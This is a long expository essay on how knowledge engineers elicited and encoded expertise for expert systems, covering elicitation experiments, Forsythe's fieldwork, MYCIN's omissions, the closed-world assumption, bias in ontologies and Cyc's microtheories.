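A grid is good at finding distinctions that an expert makes without naming them. It contains little about what to do first, and its calculations cover only the examples somebody thought to include, so this grid would not reveal that the program lacks a category for drug reactions. Like the fever threshold, the urgency row contains a value judgement, since a doctor who rates flu a 2 for urgency has already decided how much risk a family can reasonably take overnight.

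### Which methods collect the most

In the late 1980s, Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and their colleagues at Nottingham ran some of the few experiments that compared these methods. *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods* (Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow, 1999) describes the designs. Each participant did either a structured interview or a thinking-aloud session, followed by either a card sort or laddering. The researchers turned everything into if-then rules in plain English, counted the clauses, and divided the count by the total time, including transcribing and coding.

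They used this design with 32 geology students identifying igneous rocks, then with 32 geography students identifying glacial features. *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) extended it to real experts, eight on Stone Age flint tools and eight on pottery. Thinking aloud was the least efficient of the four methods, despite its popularity. Card sorts and laddering did well and tended to collect knowledge that the more natural methods missed.

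The scoring favours card sorts and laddering because their results are already close to rules and take little time to code, which helps a team with a deadline. But a clause found in any textbook counts as much as one that only a long session could uncover, and Shadbolt and colleagues report that thinking aloud did collect knowledge that was hard to get in other ways. It seems sensible to use thinking aloud on a few well-chosen cases and collect most of the categories with a quicker method. The results do not cover repertory grids, which were not among the four methods.

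The students' teachers could supply a reference answer, so the researchers could also measure how much was missing. The geology students as a group covered the subject well, but each student's sessions produced only around 30 percent of it. The study with geography students broadly confirmed this. The geology students' sessions didn't bring out much of the reasoning that identification requires. Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the students misidentified very few rocks while thinking aloud.

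The 30 percent is a share of everything in the reference answer, and a student can identify granite correctly without using every fact about it, so the figure doesn't show that experts leave out 70 percent of what they do. Students may also differ from experts with decades of practice, who could be more thorough or could have forgotten more of the steps. Testing real experts is difficult because, as Shadbolt and colleagues point out, anyone who already had a complete account of an expert's knowledge to compare against would have little need to question the expert. The figure does support running several sessions, preferably with several people.

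Knowledge is also lost after the expert finishes talking. In another experiment, researchers gave experienced knowledge engineers two transcripts about lung disease and three hours to turn them into a knowledge base. Some also received a detailed model of how diagnosis works, and some received a general scheme for dividing up knowledge. Of the 55 engineers who agreed to take part, 29 returned usable work.

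| Guidance | Engineers | Diseases identified | Pieces of knowledge recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 75% | 41% |
| Model of diagnosis | 9 | 55% | 34% |
| General scheme | 9 | 50% | 28% |

Even the best group recorded well under half of what there was to record. Engineers did better without the models, which was awkward for the field because most researchers, including Shadbolt, regarded using them as good practice. Unfamiliar models may slow people down at first and help later, and the group with the general scheme had fewer people currently doing this kind of work. The experiment was also small, and nobody had repeated it by 1999, so it justifies doubting the models more than rejecting them.

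Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987), in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, tested whether two engineers would extract the same rules. Their expert, who chose lighting for factory inspections, gave a structured interview, did a card sort, and played a version of twenty questions in which the engineer has a case in mind and the expert asks for the facts needed to solve it. Two engineers separately extracted rules from the interview and the game. These two methods produced about the same number of rules, and the card sort produced fewer. The engineers agreed slightly more often on the rules from the interview, and fewer of the rules from the game could go into the finished program. But when the team sent the expert the agreed rules to check, she accepted about the same share from each method. With only one expert, small differences like these could easily be due to her rather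 than the methods.

Shadbolt also concludes from this study that experts' opinions of a method are no guide to its value. Experts are used to talking about their work, so sorting cards can feel like a poor performance even when it yields as much knowledge as talking does. The expert's personality also matters. In one of the Nottingham studies, introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but produced more rules, so a team that picks the expert who talks most easily may end up with fewer rules.

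Burton and colleagues' most worrying result was that people who knew nothing about a subject, when put through the same procedures as experts, produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. A plausible set of rules is therefore poor evidence that the team has captured any expertise. An engineer can also fill a gap with common sense without noticing, and the added rules will look no different from the rest.

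### One expert, two kinds of system

How a team plans to represent knowledge affects what it asks experts. Henrion and Cooley (1987) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Knowledge Engineering* by applying both a rule-based expert system and a decision analysis to the same problem, diagnosing and treating root disorders in apple trees. Cooley was the expert, and Henrion thanks him in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* for contributing his knowledge of plant disease "with patience and good humor".

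For the rule-based system, an expert supplies rules that lead from signs of disease to conclusions and treatments. For a decision analysis, the same expert has to state how likely each disease is, how likely each sign is if the tree has that disease, and how good or bad each outcome would be. If a $20 treatment reliably saves a diseased tree worth $200, it is worth using when the chance of disease is above 10 percent. An expert could give the rule "treat if the disease seems likely" without mentioning either dollar amount, and a grower with cheaper trees would have no way to adjust it.

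Henrion and Cooley found that the systems differed in what the links between facts meant, how they handled uncertainty and preferences, and how much effort they took. They also found that builders of expert systems treated human reasoning as the ideal to copy, whereas decision analysts considered it unreliable and tried to improve on it. The study relied on one expert, who was also a co-author, so it can't show which approach gives better results in general.

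*A Method for Integrating Utility Analysis into an Expert System* makes a similar point about mechanical design, where rules include assumptions about how much risk the user will accept. If builders consider differences between users at all, they often rely on stereotyped situations the expert has imagined.

There are numbers for a related comparison. Kalagnanam and Henrion (1990), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, asked experienced motorcycle mechanics in what order they would test an engine's parts to find a fault as quickly as possible. They also asked how long each test takes and how likely each part is to be the cause. One of the three mechanics refused to give rules, insisting that the right tests would locate any fault, but couldn't describe those tests beyond citing long experience. The other two answered. This is one mechanic's information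 about an engine that idles badly because of the carburettor:

| Possible fault | Minutes to test | Probability | Minutes ÷ probability | Mechanic's order | Calculated order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed setting | 15 | 0.263 | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged jet | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Excess fuel from pump | 30 | 0.105 | 286 | 4 | 4 |

The expected time is the sum of each test's length multiplied by the chance of having to do it. In the mechanic's order, the first test is certain, the second happens 73.7 percent of the time, and so on, for a total of about 50 minutes. Testing for the air leak first cuts the expected time to 32 minutes.

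The quickest order always starts with the test that has the lowest ratio of time to fault probability. If two neighbouring tests take times *c*₁ and *c*₂ and have fault probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, doing test 1 first saves the time for test 2 whenever part 1 is at fault, an expected saving of *p*₁*c*₂. Doing test 2 first has an expected saving of *p*₂*c*₁. So test 1 should go first if *p*₁*c*₂ is larger, that is, if *c*₁/*p*₁ is smaller than *c*₂/*p*₂.

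Across five symptoms and both mechanics, the calculated order cut the expected time by an average of 14 percent. Kalagnanam and Henrion scored both orders using the mechanics' own estimates, and by those estimates the calculated order can't be slower. The 14 percent is therefore better understood as a measure of how far each mechanic's rules disagreed with that mechanic's estimates than as time saved on actual repairs. The estimates, rather than the rules, could be wrong, although the calculated order kept its advantage when the researchers allowed for errors in them of up to a factor of about two and a half. The two mechanics gave such different probabilities that they ranked the faults in different orders, perhaps because dealers mostly see new bikes and independent garages see old ones.

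One mechanic accepted the calculated order after an explanation, but the other rejected it because he preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine. Kalagnanam and Henrion also suggest that the mechanics' rules might have evolved to earn the garage as much as possible without the customer finding the bill unreasonable. They have no direct evidence for this. If it is true, a team could ask for the quickest method, get an honest answer, and still unintentionally build the garage's interests into the program.

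### How the questioner changes the answer

In Shadbolt's laddering transcript, the engineer asks how to tell that a rock is dacite. The geologist begins to describe a procedure, which starts with examining the fresh and weathered surfaces. The engineer interrupts to ask about its grain size, and the geologist replies, "oh, you want me to actually say what dacite is?" After that, the answers are mostly lists of rocks, which the engineer needed for the tree, but the knowledge base lost the first step of the examination.

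A leading question can do more damage than an interruption. "You'd send that child to hospital, wouldn't you?" encourages a yes, particularly from a doctor who finds it awkward to disagree or wants the project to go well. Experts may also try to please by being consistent. Shadbolt observes that academic specialists can feel obliged to give a coherent account of their field, whereas people who do the job every day care more about what works. An engineer who likes neat rules may find the academic easier to work with and wrongly conclude that the academic's knowledge is better.

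When estimating numbers, people also tend to anchor, staying too close to the first figure they think of or hear. If the engineer asks whether a rule deserves about 0.8, the expert may move to 0.7 but is unlikely to reach 0.3. People also tend to use the ends and the middle of a probability scale and neglect the rest. Shadbolt reports that even experienced doctors can't assess probabilities accurately in their own fields, and that many engineers therefore avoid uncertainty wherever possible. But leaving out the doubtful number can produce an unqualified rule, like the one about light-coloured rocks and quartz.

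Engineers can take some precautions when planning interviews. Wood and Ford (1993) designed a four-phase interview in which the engineer starts with the expert's own terms and only then asks how the concepts relate, partly to avoid oversimplifying complex ideas. Fixed questions like Shadbolt's also make the engineer less likely to improvise leading ones. When asking for a number, the engineer can get the expert's figure before mentioning any other, and ask again on another day.

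During and after the session, the engineer can explain the knowledge back to the expert, who corrects any misunderstandings. This catches plain errors, but a polite expert may accept a rule because it sounds reasonable, and common sense is enough to produce such rules. Asking the expert for a case where the rule would fail makes it harder to simply agree. Having two engineers code the same recording separately, as Schweickert and colleagues did, shows where the rules depend on the engineer. Shadbolt and colleagues had mixed results when they showed experts their own rules. This affected how much knowledge later sessions collected in one study, but had no effect in another with 24 participants.

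Experts can also teach without explaining much. Gaines points out that a trainer who doesn't understand a skill in detail can still pass it on by telling the learner which attempts were right and wrong. Ripple-down rules, a method for building knowledge bases, uses a similar idea: the expert corrects the program's answers to real cases as they come up.

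## What knowledge engineers leave out

Engineers choose an elicitation method partly according to what they think knowledge is. If they think it consists of facts in an expert's head, they will interview the expert and probably won't spend a week watching nurses work. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied knowledge engineers' beliefs about knowledge and argued that those beliefs left predictable gaps in the programs they built.

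### Forsythe in the laboratories

Forsythe interviewed knowledge engineers at several academic laboratories and watched them work. Kaplan, Lau and colleagues say in the outline of a conference panel that included her that she did research in software laboratories for nine years. She also helped design a medical program at the University of Pittsburgh with Bruce Buchanan, who had helped start DENDRAL.

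Forsythe noticed that engineers' descriptions of their own work left out much of the social and routine work that the technical part depended on. To take an invented example, an engineer might spend a morning talking a busy doctor into another session, sorting out a mix-up over files and writing one rule, then report only having written the rule. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star had called this kind of omission "deleting the social". Forsythe argued that engineers also deleted the cultural, including their own part in selecting and interpreting what experts told them.

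Engineers who overlook this work in their own jobs will probably overlook it in the expert's job too. A hospital doctor also chases missing test results and knows which colleague to ring about an odd rash, but neither is likely to come up in an interview about diagnosis.

Roy's essay *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, written for an MIT course on the history of computing, lists seven differences Forsythe found between how engineers and social scientists think about knowledge. In much of the list, engineers treat knowledge as something that individuals hold, that can be stated, and that doesn't depend on context. The telephone fever program from earlier sections can show what each of these assumptions would leave out.

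Knowledge engineers who assume that everything useful is in the expert's mind can miss what other people know. Whether a family can get to hospital at midnight, for example, may depend on a bus timetable that the receptionist knows and the paediatrician doesn't. If they assume that people can put everything they know into words, they will rely on interviews and see no need to sit beside the nurse who can hear from a baby's cry that something is wrong. If they assume that knowledge doesn't depend on context, they will expect a threshold that works in a city to work on an island where the nearest hospital is a ferry ride away.

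Builders of expert systems said a program fell off the "knowledge cliff" when it did well on the cases it was designed for but failed abruptly just outside them. They considered this a technical problem. Forsythe thought their assumptions were also to blame, since the builders had left out the ordinary knowledge that people use when a case doesn't fit the textbook.

Forsythe spent years with the engineers and could compare their words with their behaviour, so her fieldwork is good evidence of what they assumed. It is weaker evidence that those assumptions caused the failures. To show that, someone would have to compare teams that held different assumptions but built similar programs. Even a team that fully agreed with Forsythe might have had no way to turn the nurse's skill at interpreting a cry into a rule.

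### Objections to Forsythe

Fleck challenged Forsythe's account in *Knowing Engineers?*. She titled her reply *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology*, using the abbreviation for science and technology studies, so the quarrel was at least partly about how scholars in that field portrayed anthropology, her own discipline. AcaWiki's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a reader's note on her collected essays, describes her in this exchange as "an unabashedly critical scholar".

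Roy makes a different objection. He thinks the engineers Forsythe met were unusually unaware of what other AI researchers were saying about knowledge. In 1993, for instance, Randall Davis and colleagues described any representation of knowledge as a stand-in for the real thing that unavoidably omits something and commits its builders to a view of what exists. Roy suspects the engineers' narrow idea of knowledge came from their tools, because people who write for a program that accepts only if-then rules will come to think of knowledge as if-then rules.

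Some people in knowledge engineering had noticed the same problems as Forsythe, so her description doesn't fit everyone in the field. Gaines's list of ways an expert's account can fail covers several of these problems. But a project could easily accept the list in principle and still budget only for interviews.

If Roy is right about the tools, a team that can represent knowledge in richer ways should leave less out. The program Forsythe worked on at Pittsburgh is a partial test of this, because it did much more than apply if-then rules and its team included an anthropologist.

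### Explaining migraine to patients

*An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) describes a program for people with migraine. Before an appointment, the patient answered about 50 on-screen questions, and the program printed a summary for the doctor. After the appointment, the doctor or a nurse entered the diagnosis and prescription. The program then wrote an information sheet for that patient, who could click on highlighted phrases to learn more.

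The team began by assuming that patients knew little about their condition and would want textbook information about the physiology of migraine and the side effects of drugs. Neurologists told the team that both assumptions were right.

Fieldworkers then spent 70 hours watching neurology appointments at seven sites. They observed 78 patients, of whom 29 had headaches, and separately interviewed 12 people with migraine outside the clinic. Both assumptions turned out to be wrong. People with migraine typically knew a great deal about it, but what they knew came from experience of their own attacks rather than from general medicine. The team collected 166 questions and other requests for information and proposed that patients' concerns came in this order:

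1. Is this something major, such as a stroke or a brain tumour?
2. How does it fit with what I know about my body and my life?
3. What will I have to do about it, and how will it affect things like work and driving?
4. Why is this happening to me?
5. What is a migraine, and how does my drug work?

The neurologists had expected patients to care most about the last of these. The team only hypothesized that everyone has the same order of concerns, and twelve interviews and 29 headache patients are too few to establish this. But the evidence is enough to cast serious doubt on the original plan to build a conventional tutoring program.

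Ferguson, in *Necessary Reading*, recalls Forsythe telling him that most of the migraine patients had never asked their doctor the question that troubled them most during a bad attack, whether they could die of it. Doctors knew that migraine doesn't kill people, considered the question trivial and somehow discouraged it. Buchanan and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors asked 91 percent of the 771 questions recorded in 21 medical conversations. An engineer who interviewed only neurologists would therefore have got a confident but wrong answer about what patients wanted to know.

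In response, the team gave every user information about these fears, whether or not the user had mentioned them. This is about the clearest case in the literature of researchers using fieldwork to find a gap that experts could not have filled.

Forsythe nevertheless criticised the project in a later essay, which Ferguson summarises. The builders excluded the possibility that domestic violence was connected with many of the women's migraines, though the fieldworkers' interviews suggested that it was. The team included two doctors from the migraine clinic but no nurses, even though nurses had more contact with patients and more experience teaching them. Four of the other team members had migraines themselves. In private, they had told Forsythe about the pain and fear and how little medicine had helped, but in meetings they spoke only as professionals. The two doctors, neither of whom had migraines,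 spoke for the patients, and nobody contradicted them.

The interviews included only eight women, too few to show how common a link with violence is, but the team didn't need to know that to add a question about it. The example summary that Buchanan and colleagues print lists "emotional stress" as the only trigger for the patient's headaches. That phrase could refer to a deadline or a violent husband, and a hurried doctor might not ask which.

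The program also favored the doctor in a less obvious way. It planned each piece of text around a goal, and one goal was to "make the hearer believe that the diagnosis is migraine". To do this, it listed the typical symptoms, reminded the patient which ones they had reported, and added that migraine often runs in families. This helps a frightened patient if the diagnosis is correct, but it also makes patients less likely to question a wrong one. The paper quotes the neurologist Oliver Sacks on how often doctors have misdiagnosed migraine.

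The project is evidence against Roy's explanation, because its builders had better tools and still left out important concerns. Who was on the team and who felt able to speak seem to have mattered more. But this was only one project, and the account of its meetings comes from a participant who disagreed with how they went.

### The reluctant expert

Marianne LaFrance, at Boston College, studied how beginners in knowledge engineering thought about the experts they would question. She gave several groups of them the opening of a story in which an engineer meets an expert who is reluctant to cooperate and may fear losing their job to the finished system. The beginners wrote the rest. After analysing their stories, LaFrance concluded in 1991 that they thought of the expert more as a tool to be used than as a person to be respected.

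The National Science Foundation had given LaFrance $75,170 to study the values of people who built these systems, including their unstated values. Asking for a story suits that aim, because people may have a fictional engineer do things they wouldn't admit wanting to do themselves. But stories by novices can't show how experienced engineers treated real experts. The opening also presents the expert's reluctance as the engineer's problem, which may have encouraged the novices to write about overcoming it.

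An engineer who treats an expert's reluctance as an obstacle could lose knowledge as well as behave badly. The expert might be reluctant because they expect a manager to use the program on patients it doesn't suit, or because they know their rules work only when somebody experienced is watching. If the engineer coaxes the rules out anyway, the program will contain the rules but not the expert's warning about their use.

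### What engineers add

Forsythe was an outsider to the field, but Clancey came to similar conclusions about his own team on MYCIN. The team had believed that engineers merely transferred knowledge from experts to users. Clancey writes that this view made engineers like priests who receive the word from above and "add nothing to the content".

MYCIN's engineers added a lot to what doctors told them. From 1975 to 1977, they put considerable effort into designing and testing different versions of a structure for reasoning about several samples taken from the same part of a patient's body at different times. No doctor had such a structure ready to give them, so the engineers had to work out what the program should treat as separate and what it should connect.

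Knowledge engineers could also add knowledge to a system without writing it down. Clancey gives the example of rules that check both a patient's age and whether the patient is an alcoholic. The inference engine checks conditions in order, so if the engineer puts the age condition first, a young child fails it and the program skips the question about alcoholism. The assumption that young children aren't alcoholics appears only in the order of the conditions, and a doctor who checked each condition for medical accuracy would probably not notice it. If the engineer wrote a separate rule that a patient under 13 is probably not an alcoholic, the doctor could see it and object to the age cutoff.

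Other rules left out the reason for a medical decision. When Clancey was new to the project, he was puzzled by a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under seven. He understood the words but not why the rule was right. The usual reason is that tetracycline can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows this can see that the rule contains a value judgement about whether avoiding a lasting cosmetic harm is worth withholding the drug. The rule as written doesn't distinguish between a mild infection with other treatments available, where it is sensible, and a dangerous infection that nothing else will treat, where most parents would surely accept the stains.

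The transfer view encourages modesty, which is useful because engineers can easily fill gaps with their own common sense. But it also discourages people from checking the engineer's work. If the engineer supposedly added nothing, any error must have come from the expert, so reviewers will check only whether the expert's statements were correct. It would make more sense to record which parts came from the engineer and have someone check those too.

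### Treating missing facts as false

Many programs use the closed-world assumption, which means they treat anything they can't find in or work out from their knowledge base as false. A gap in the knowledge base does little harm if the program treats the missing information as unknown instead.

John McCarthy gives an example in his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), and credits the idea to Raymond Reiter. A knowledge base contains statements that birds and aeroplanes can fly, but none about whether camels can. Under the closed-world assumption, the program concludes that camels can't fly. The builders don't have to list everything that can't fly, and if somebody discovers a flying camel, the builders can add one statement without removing any others.

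Suppose *K* is the knowledge base and *p* is any simple statement about a particular thing, such as "Ben is allergic to penicillin". If *p* doesn't follow from *K*, the program adds "not *p*". The program withdraws "not *p*" as soon as somebody records *p*, whereas in ordinary mathematical logic a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion.

The assumption is safe when the records are complete. If an airline's full timetable lists no flight at three o'clock, there isn't one. Medical records are seldom complete. In an invented example, a clinic's program offers children penicillin for certain throat infections unless they are allergic to it.

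| Child | Allergy on record | What happened | Program's conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Penicillin | Her parents reported an allergy | Allergic | Correctly avoids penicillin |
| Ben | None | His parents said he has no allergies | Not allergic | Correctly offers penicillin |
| Chloe | None | Nobody asked, and she is allergic | Not allergic | Offers a dangerous drug |

Ben's and Chloe's records are identical, so any rule about allergies will treat them the same way. The builders also have to record whether anyone asked the parents about allergies. They can then apply the closed-world assumption only to children whose parents answered, and have the program ask about the rest.

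A program that assumes anything it can't derive is false can contradict its own knowledge base when that knowledge is partial. Suppose Dev's mother remembers that either amoxicillin or erythromycin gave him a bad rash, but not which. The knowledge base contains "Dev is allergic to amoxicillin or erythromycin". The program can't derive that he is allergic to amoxicillin, so it adds that he isn't. It does the same for erythromycin. Together, these two conclusions contradict what his mother said. A program that checked one drug at a time might never detect the contradiction, and would approve both drugs.

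Whether to assume "no" or to ask is partly a value judgement. Asking every parent about every drug would make the phone calls longer and keep other families waiting. Asking about a dangerous allergy is worth the time, but the program might as well assume that a child doesn't mind the taste of banana.

MYCIN let a doctor answer UNKNOWN to its questions, but its users could still misinterpret omissions in its output. If a list of recommended treatments leaves one out, a reader who assumes the list is complete will conclude that the patient doesn't need that treatment.

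### The cholera patient

According to the 1984 version of McCarthy's lecture, if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

Cholera kills mainly through diarrhoea, which drains the body of water and salts, so replacing them is the urgent part of the treatment. The part of the lecture on *Common Sense Knowledge* explains that the damaged intestines go on losing fluid while the antibiotic is working. MYCIN could not reason about whether a patient would lose too much fluid before the drug worked, because it matched facts about the patient to a treatment and never predicted what the treatment would do. For the same reason, it could not tell a doctor what would happen if they gave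 the patient penicillin.

McCarthy traces this to what MYCIN could represent, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. The program asked many questions about the patient but could not compare one patient with another, so it would have been hard to adapt it to learn from its results.

MYCIN was meant to advise on meningitis and infections of the blood, so the cholera case doesn't show that it did its job badly, and a real doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea. McCarthy accepts this. Answering a question after the lecture, he said that the physician "is supposed to supply the common sense" and that it was unclear whether MYCIN itself needed any. The doctors who wrote its rules had considered the effects of the treatments, so the program often didn't need to predict them.

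The more serious fault was that MYCIN accepted the case at all. Bobrow and colleagues observe that programs of this kind often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. The team could reasonably leave out cholera, but it needed to record that omission in the program. An engineer could have written a rule in a few minutes that rejected gut infections or printed a reminder about fluids.

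Such a rule would fix only the cholera case. McCarthy considered the general problem of representing what people know about several things happening at once to be one of the major unsolved problems in AI. An engineer in 1984 could not have solved it by being more observant, so Forsythe's argument can explain at most part of MYCIN's failure.

Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. When McCarthy asked whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors, some thought it would be fine if somebody kept its knowledge up to date. Others thought the program was far from usable because it had no information about its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that some of the second group underestimated doctors, since programmers tend to think their users are idiots. He may have been right about doctors who had read the documentation, but a tired doctor is more likely to assume the printout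 covers the whole treatment.

### Leaving things out on purpose

Every knowledge base omits nearly everything, so the number of omissions says little about its quality. Some of them make the program better.

A team may drop a sign because doctors read it inconsistently. In an invented test, two doctors each examine the same 100 feverish children and each decide that 50 look pale. They agree about 60 of the children. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so they have achieved only 10 of the 50 further agreements that were possible. Statisticians call this fraction kappa:

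κ = (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2.

With a rule based on paleness, many children would go to hospital or stay home depending on which doctor had looked at them. Leaving paleness out makes the advice more consistent, but if one of the doctors is very good at judging it, the program loses a useful sign. Before dropping it, the team could also train the doctors or replace "looks pale" with something easier to judge.

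Leaving out a reason can also make a rule useful in more cases. Clancey discusses a strategy in NEOMYCIN, MYCIN's successor, of asking a general question before a specific one. A doctor in a hurry might do this when the specific finding is rare. If the engineers wrote those conditions into the rule, the program would need data on how rare every finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It would also stop using the strategy in other situations where it might help. The tetracycline rule is different because its missing reason is a trade-off that a doctor might want to make the other way.

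In these cases somebody knew about the omission and could defend it. By contrast, nobody on the migraine team had decided that patients' fear of dying was unimportant; the subject had not come up until the fieldwork. The team also left out domestic violence, but in that case the fieldworkers had noticed the possibility and the builders excluded it. More fieldwork would not have prevented this omission, because the fieldworkers did not have the final say.

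A team can look for gaps it hasn't noticed by asking outsiders to make the program fail. Clancey wished he had given MYCIN to medical students, shown them some cases it handled well, and challenged them to find cases in the clinic that it couldn't handle. Explaining each failure would have tested their understanding of both the program and the medicine. The students might well have tried a case of cholera. They would have been less likely to discover what patients were afraid to ask, so a team would also need to talk to patients away from their doctors.

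The team can keep a list of the gaps it does know about, with who decided on each one and why. The fever program's list might include paleness, which the doctors dropped because they couldn't agree on it, and drug reactions, with nothing written beside them. A new engineer could notice the missing explanation and ask about it. A nurse who has just taken a call about a rash after antibiotics could check the list and learn that the program was never meant to handle drug reactions.

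## Choosing categories and common-sense facts

The fever program can't record a drug reaction because its builders left that out when they chose its categories. Builders have to choose categories before they enter any facts, since every fact must be about something the program has a term for. Computer scientists call a formal list of categories and the relationships between them an ontology.

Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*, call such decisions ontological commitments. They compare them to "a strong pair of glasses", which sharpens some parts of the world and blurs others. One of their examples is INTERNIST-1, which diagnosed patients by comparing them with a profile of a typical case of each disease. Its team also had to arrange the profiles, and sorted them by organ, under headings such as liver disease and kidney disease.

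Finally, the team had to decide what counted as a disease. Davis and colleagues mention alcoholism, homosexuality and chronic fatigue syndrome as conditions whose status doctors debated. *Bias in ontologies* (Keet, 2021) reports that American psychiatry's manual of mental disorders included homosexuality until 1987. A builder who copied the manual's list before then would have copied that value judgement too, probably without thinking of it as a decision.

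Davis and colleagues don't consider commitments a fault. Engineers often treat a circuit as separate components with signals that travel between them instantly. This is false, but it works well until the speed of the signals matters. A commitment is bad when it blurs something important to the people who use the program or have records in it.

### An ontology of marriage

Suppose an insurer wants a program to work out whom a company's health plan covers. In this invented example, which borrows two statements that Keet discusses, the builders write:

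1. Every person has exactly one gender, female or male.
2. Every employee is married to at most one person.
3. The plan covers each employee and the person they are married to.

In description logic, a notation for ontologies, the second statement is

Employee ⊑ ≤1 marriedTo.Spouse,

where ⊑ means that everything on the left belongs to the class on the right. Four employees then join the plan.

| Employee | Situation | Result |
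|---|---|---|
| Yusuf | Lawfully married to Amina and Leila | The program concludes that Amina and Leila are the same person |
| Sam | Has a passport with X for gender | The program concludes that Sam is female or male |
| Priya | Has lived with her partner for 20 years, unmarried | Nobody can record the partner |
| Ruth | Widowed last month | Nobody can record that she was married until then |

Yusuf's absurd-looking result follows from the rules. Reasoning programs for ontologies usually allow one person to have two names. If the rules limit Yusuf to one wife and the records list two, the program concludes that both names belong to the same woman. If a clerk then adds that Amina and Leila are different people, the program reports a contradiction, even though everything the clerk typed was true.

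The program has no terms for partners and dates, so asking Priya and Ruth more questions would not help, because it has nowhere to put their answers. Questions would help if the closed-world assumption had turned a missing fact into a "no". The builders can fix this by adding the terms. Sam's problem is harder because the first statement rules Sam out. Leaving the gender box blank changes nothing, and entering "neither" creates a contradiction. Somebody has to withdraw the statement, and other programs may depend on it.

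Keet argues that any answer about whom people can marry, and how many, contains a bias. She recommends that a shared ontology allow the most permissive arrangement and that each organisation put restrictions in its own database. This would help Yusuf, but restrictions can also be useful. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) says a common-sense program could find mistakes in personnel records, such as employees who seem to have several spouses at once or to have been hired before they were born. The check for several spouses would mostly catch typing errors in some countries, but where polygamy is legal it would also flag lawful marriages. The program could keep most of the benefit by asking someone to confirm such entries instead of rejecting them.

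### Keet's eight sources of bias

Keet, a computer scientist at the University of Cape Town, sorts the sources of bias in ontologies into eight types. She considers some of them deliberate choices, while others can also be introduced unnoticed.

| Source | Example | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | Whether abstract things exist | Yes |
| Purpose | Recording ventilation as a treatment or as a yes/no box | Yes |
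| Science | Whether a virus is an organism | Yes |
| Level of detail | Recording a bombed state hospital as a "government building" | Either |
| Language | One English word for rivers, where French has *fleuve* and *rivière* | Either |
| Society and culture | Assuming that people who pay on delivery pay in cash | Either |
| Politics or religion | Calling a group "terrorist" or "aggrieved" | Either |
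| Economics | Whether obesity is a disease, which affects who pays for treatment | Yes |

One of her examples comes from Genet, an ontology of ethical theories that she helped to build. It is meant to let people adjust a robot's behaviour to its owner's moral views, whether those are utilitarian or based on divine commands. In Genet, four kinds of things can have moral standing: humans, other animals, nature and other sentient beings.

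Suppose an owner believes that robots have moral standing too, and adds them. The owner also states that robots aren't humans, animals or part of nature. Since Genet's list is complete, the program concludes that robots are sentient, the only remaining possibility. If the owner denies this as well, the program concludes that there can't be any robots. The owner could change the original list, but their version would then be incompatible with everyone else's. An ontology designed to accommodate rival ethical theories therefore settles a question on which their supporters disagree.

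Keet also examined three COVID-19 ontologies from mid-2020 and found social and political biases in all of them. One let users record a spouse as infected, but no other family member. Another, for indexing research papers, listed male as the only sex. The third classed drugs in clinical trials as COVID-19 drugs, so a search for COVID-19 drugs would have returned hydroxychloroquine, which no country had approved for treating the disease.

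Some of these findings may reflect unfinished work rather than bias. The ontology with only one sex also listed only ten countries, and it wrongly included West Africa as one of them. Keet accepts that you can't tell from an omission alone whether the builders chose it or ran out of time. Her types of bias also overlap, and she judged the three ontologies herself. The types are probably more useful as a checklist for reviewing an ontology, including one drafted with a language model, than for measuring how biased it is.

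### Cyc and its microtheories

Most ontologies cover one subject, but Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to cover everyday life. *CYC*, an early article by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), presented common-sense knowledge as a cure for brittleness, because a program faced with a problem its builders hadn't foreseen could fall back on what everybody knows.

People rarely write common-sense knowledge down because it would sound insulting. Cyc's staff wrote, for example, that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Lenat reports that by 1995 the project had taken about a person-century of work, and staff had written roughly a million statements by hand, using about 100,000 concepts.

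Lenat concluded that a program could not learn much by reading until it already knew a great deal. To understand "the box is in the pen", for example, a reader has to know that a box fits inside an animal pen but not inside a writing pen. The staff would therefore enter enough knowledge by hand for Cyc to start learning the rest from text in the mid-1990s.

The program's builders gave up certainty factors because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Instead, the program treated each statement as true by default and weighed arguments for and against a conclusion.

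At first, all of Cyc's statements also had to be consistent with one another. Lenat (1998) recalls in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* that this became increasingly difficult, and that the team divided Cyc into contexts, or microtheories, in 1989, when it passed 100,000 rules. *Microtheory*, a glossary entry from Cyc's current owner, Cycorp, defines the term as a group of statements that share a set of assumptions. Pigs can talk in the microtheory for *Animal Farm*, and this does not contradict anything in a microtheory about farming.

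Lenat explains how a statement can move between contexts. Suppose a microtheory about infantry combat assumes that people are male unless stated otherwise, and includes the rule "almost everyone over 30 has a wife". To use this rule in a context without those assumptions, the program has to add them to the rule, which becomes "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife".

This works only if somebody has written the assumptions down. For the rule "if it's raining outside, carry an umbrella", Lenat lists more than twenty, including that the person is not a baby, has a free hand and lives in a culture that uses umbrellas against rain. He compares believing you have found them all to a programmer believing they have found the last bug. In practice, Cyc's staff wrote down very few assumptions because doing so had little short-term benefit.

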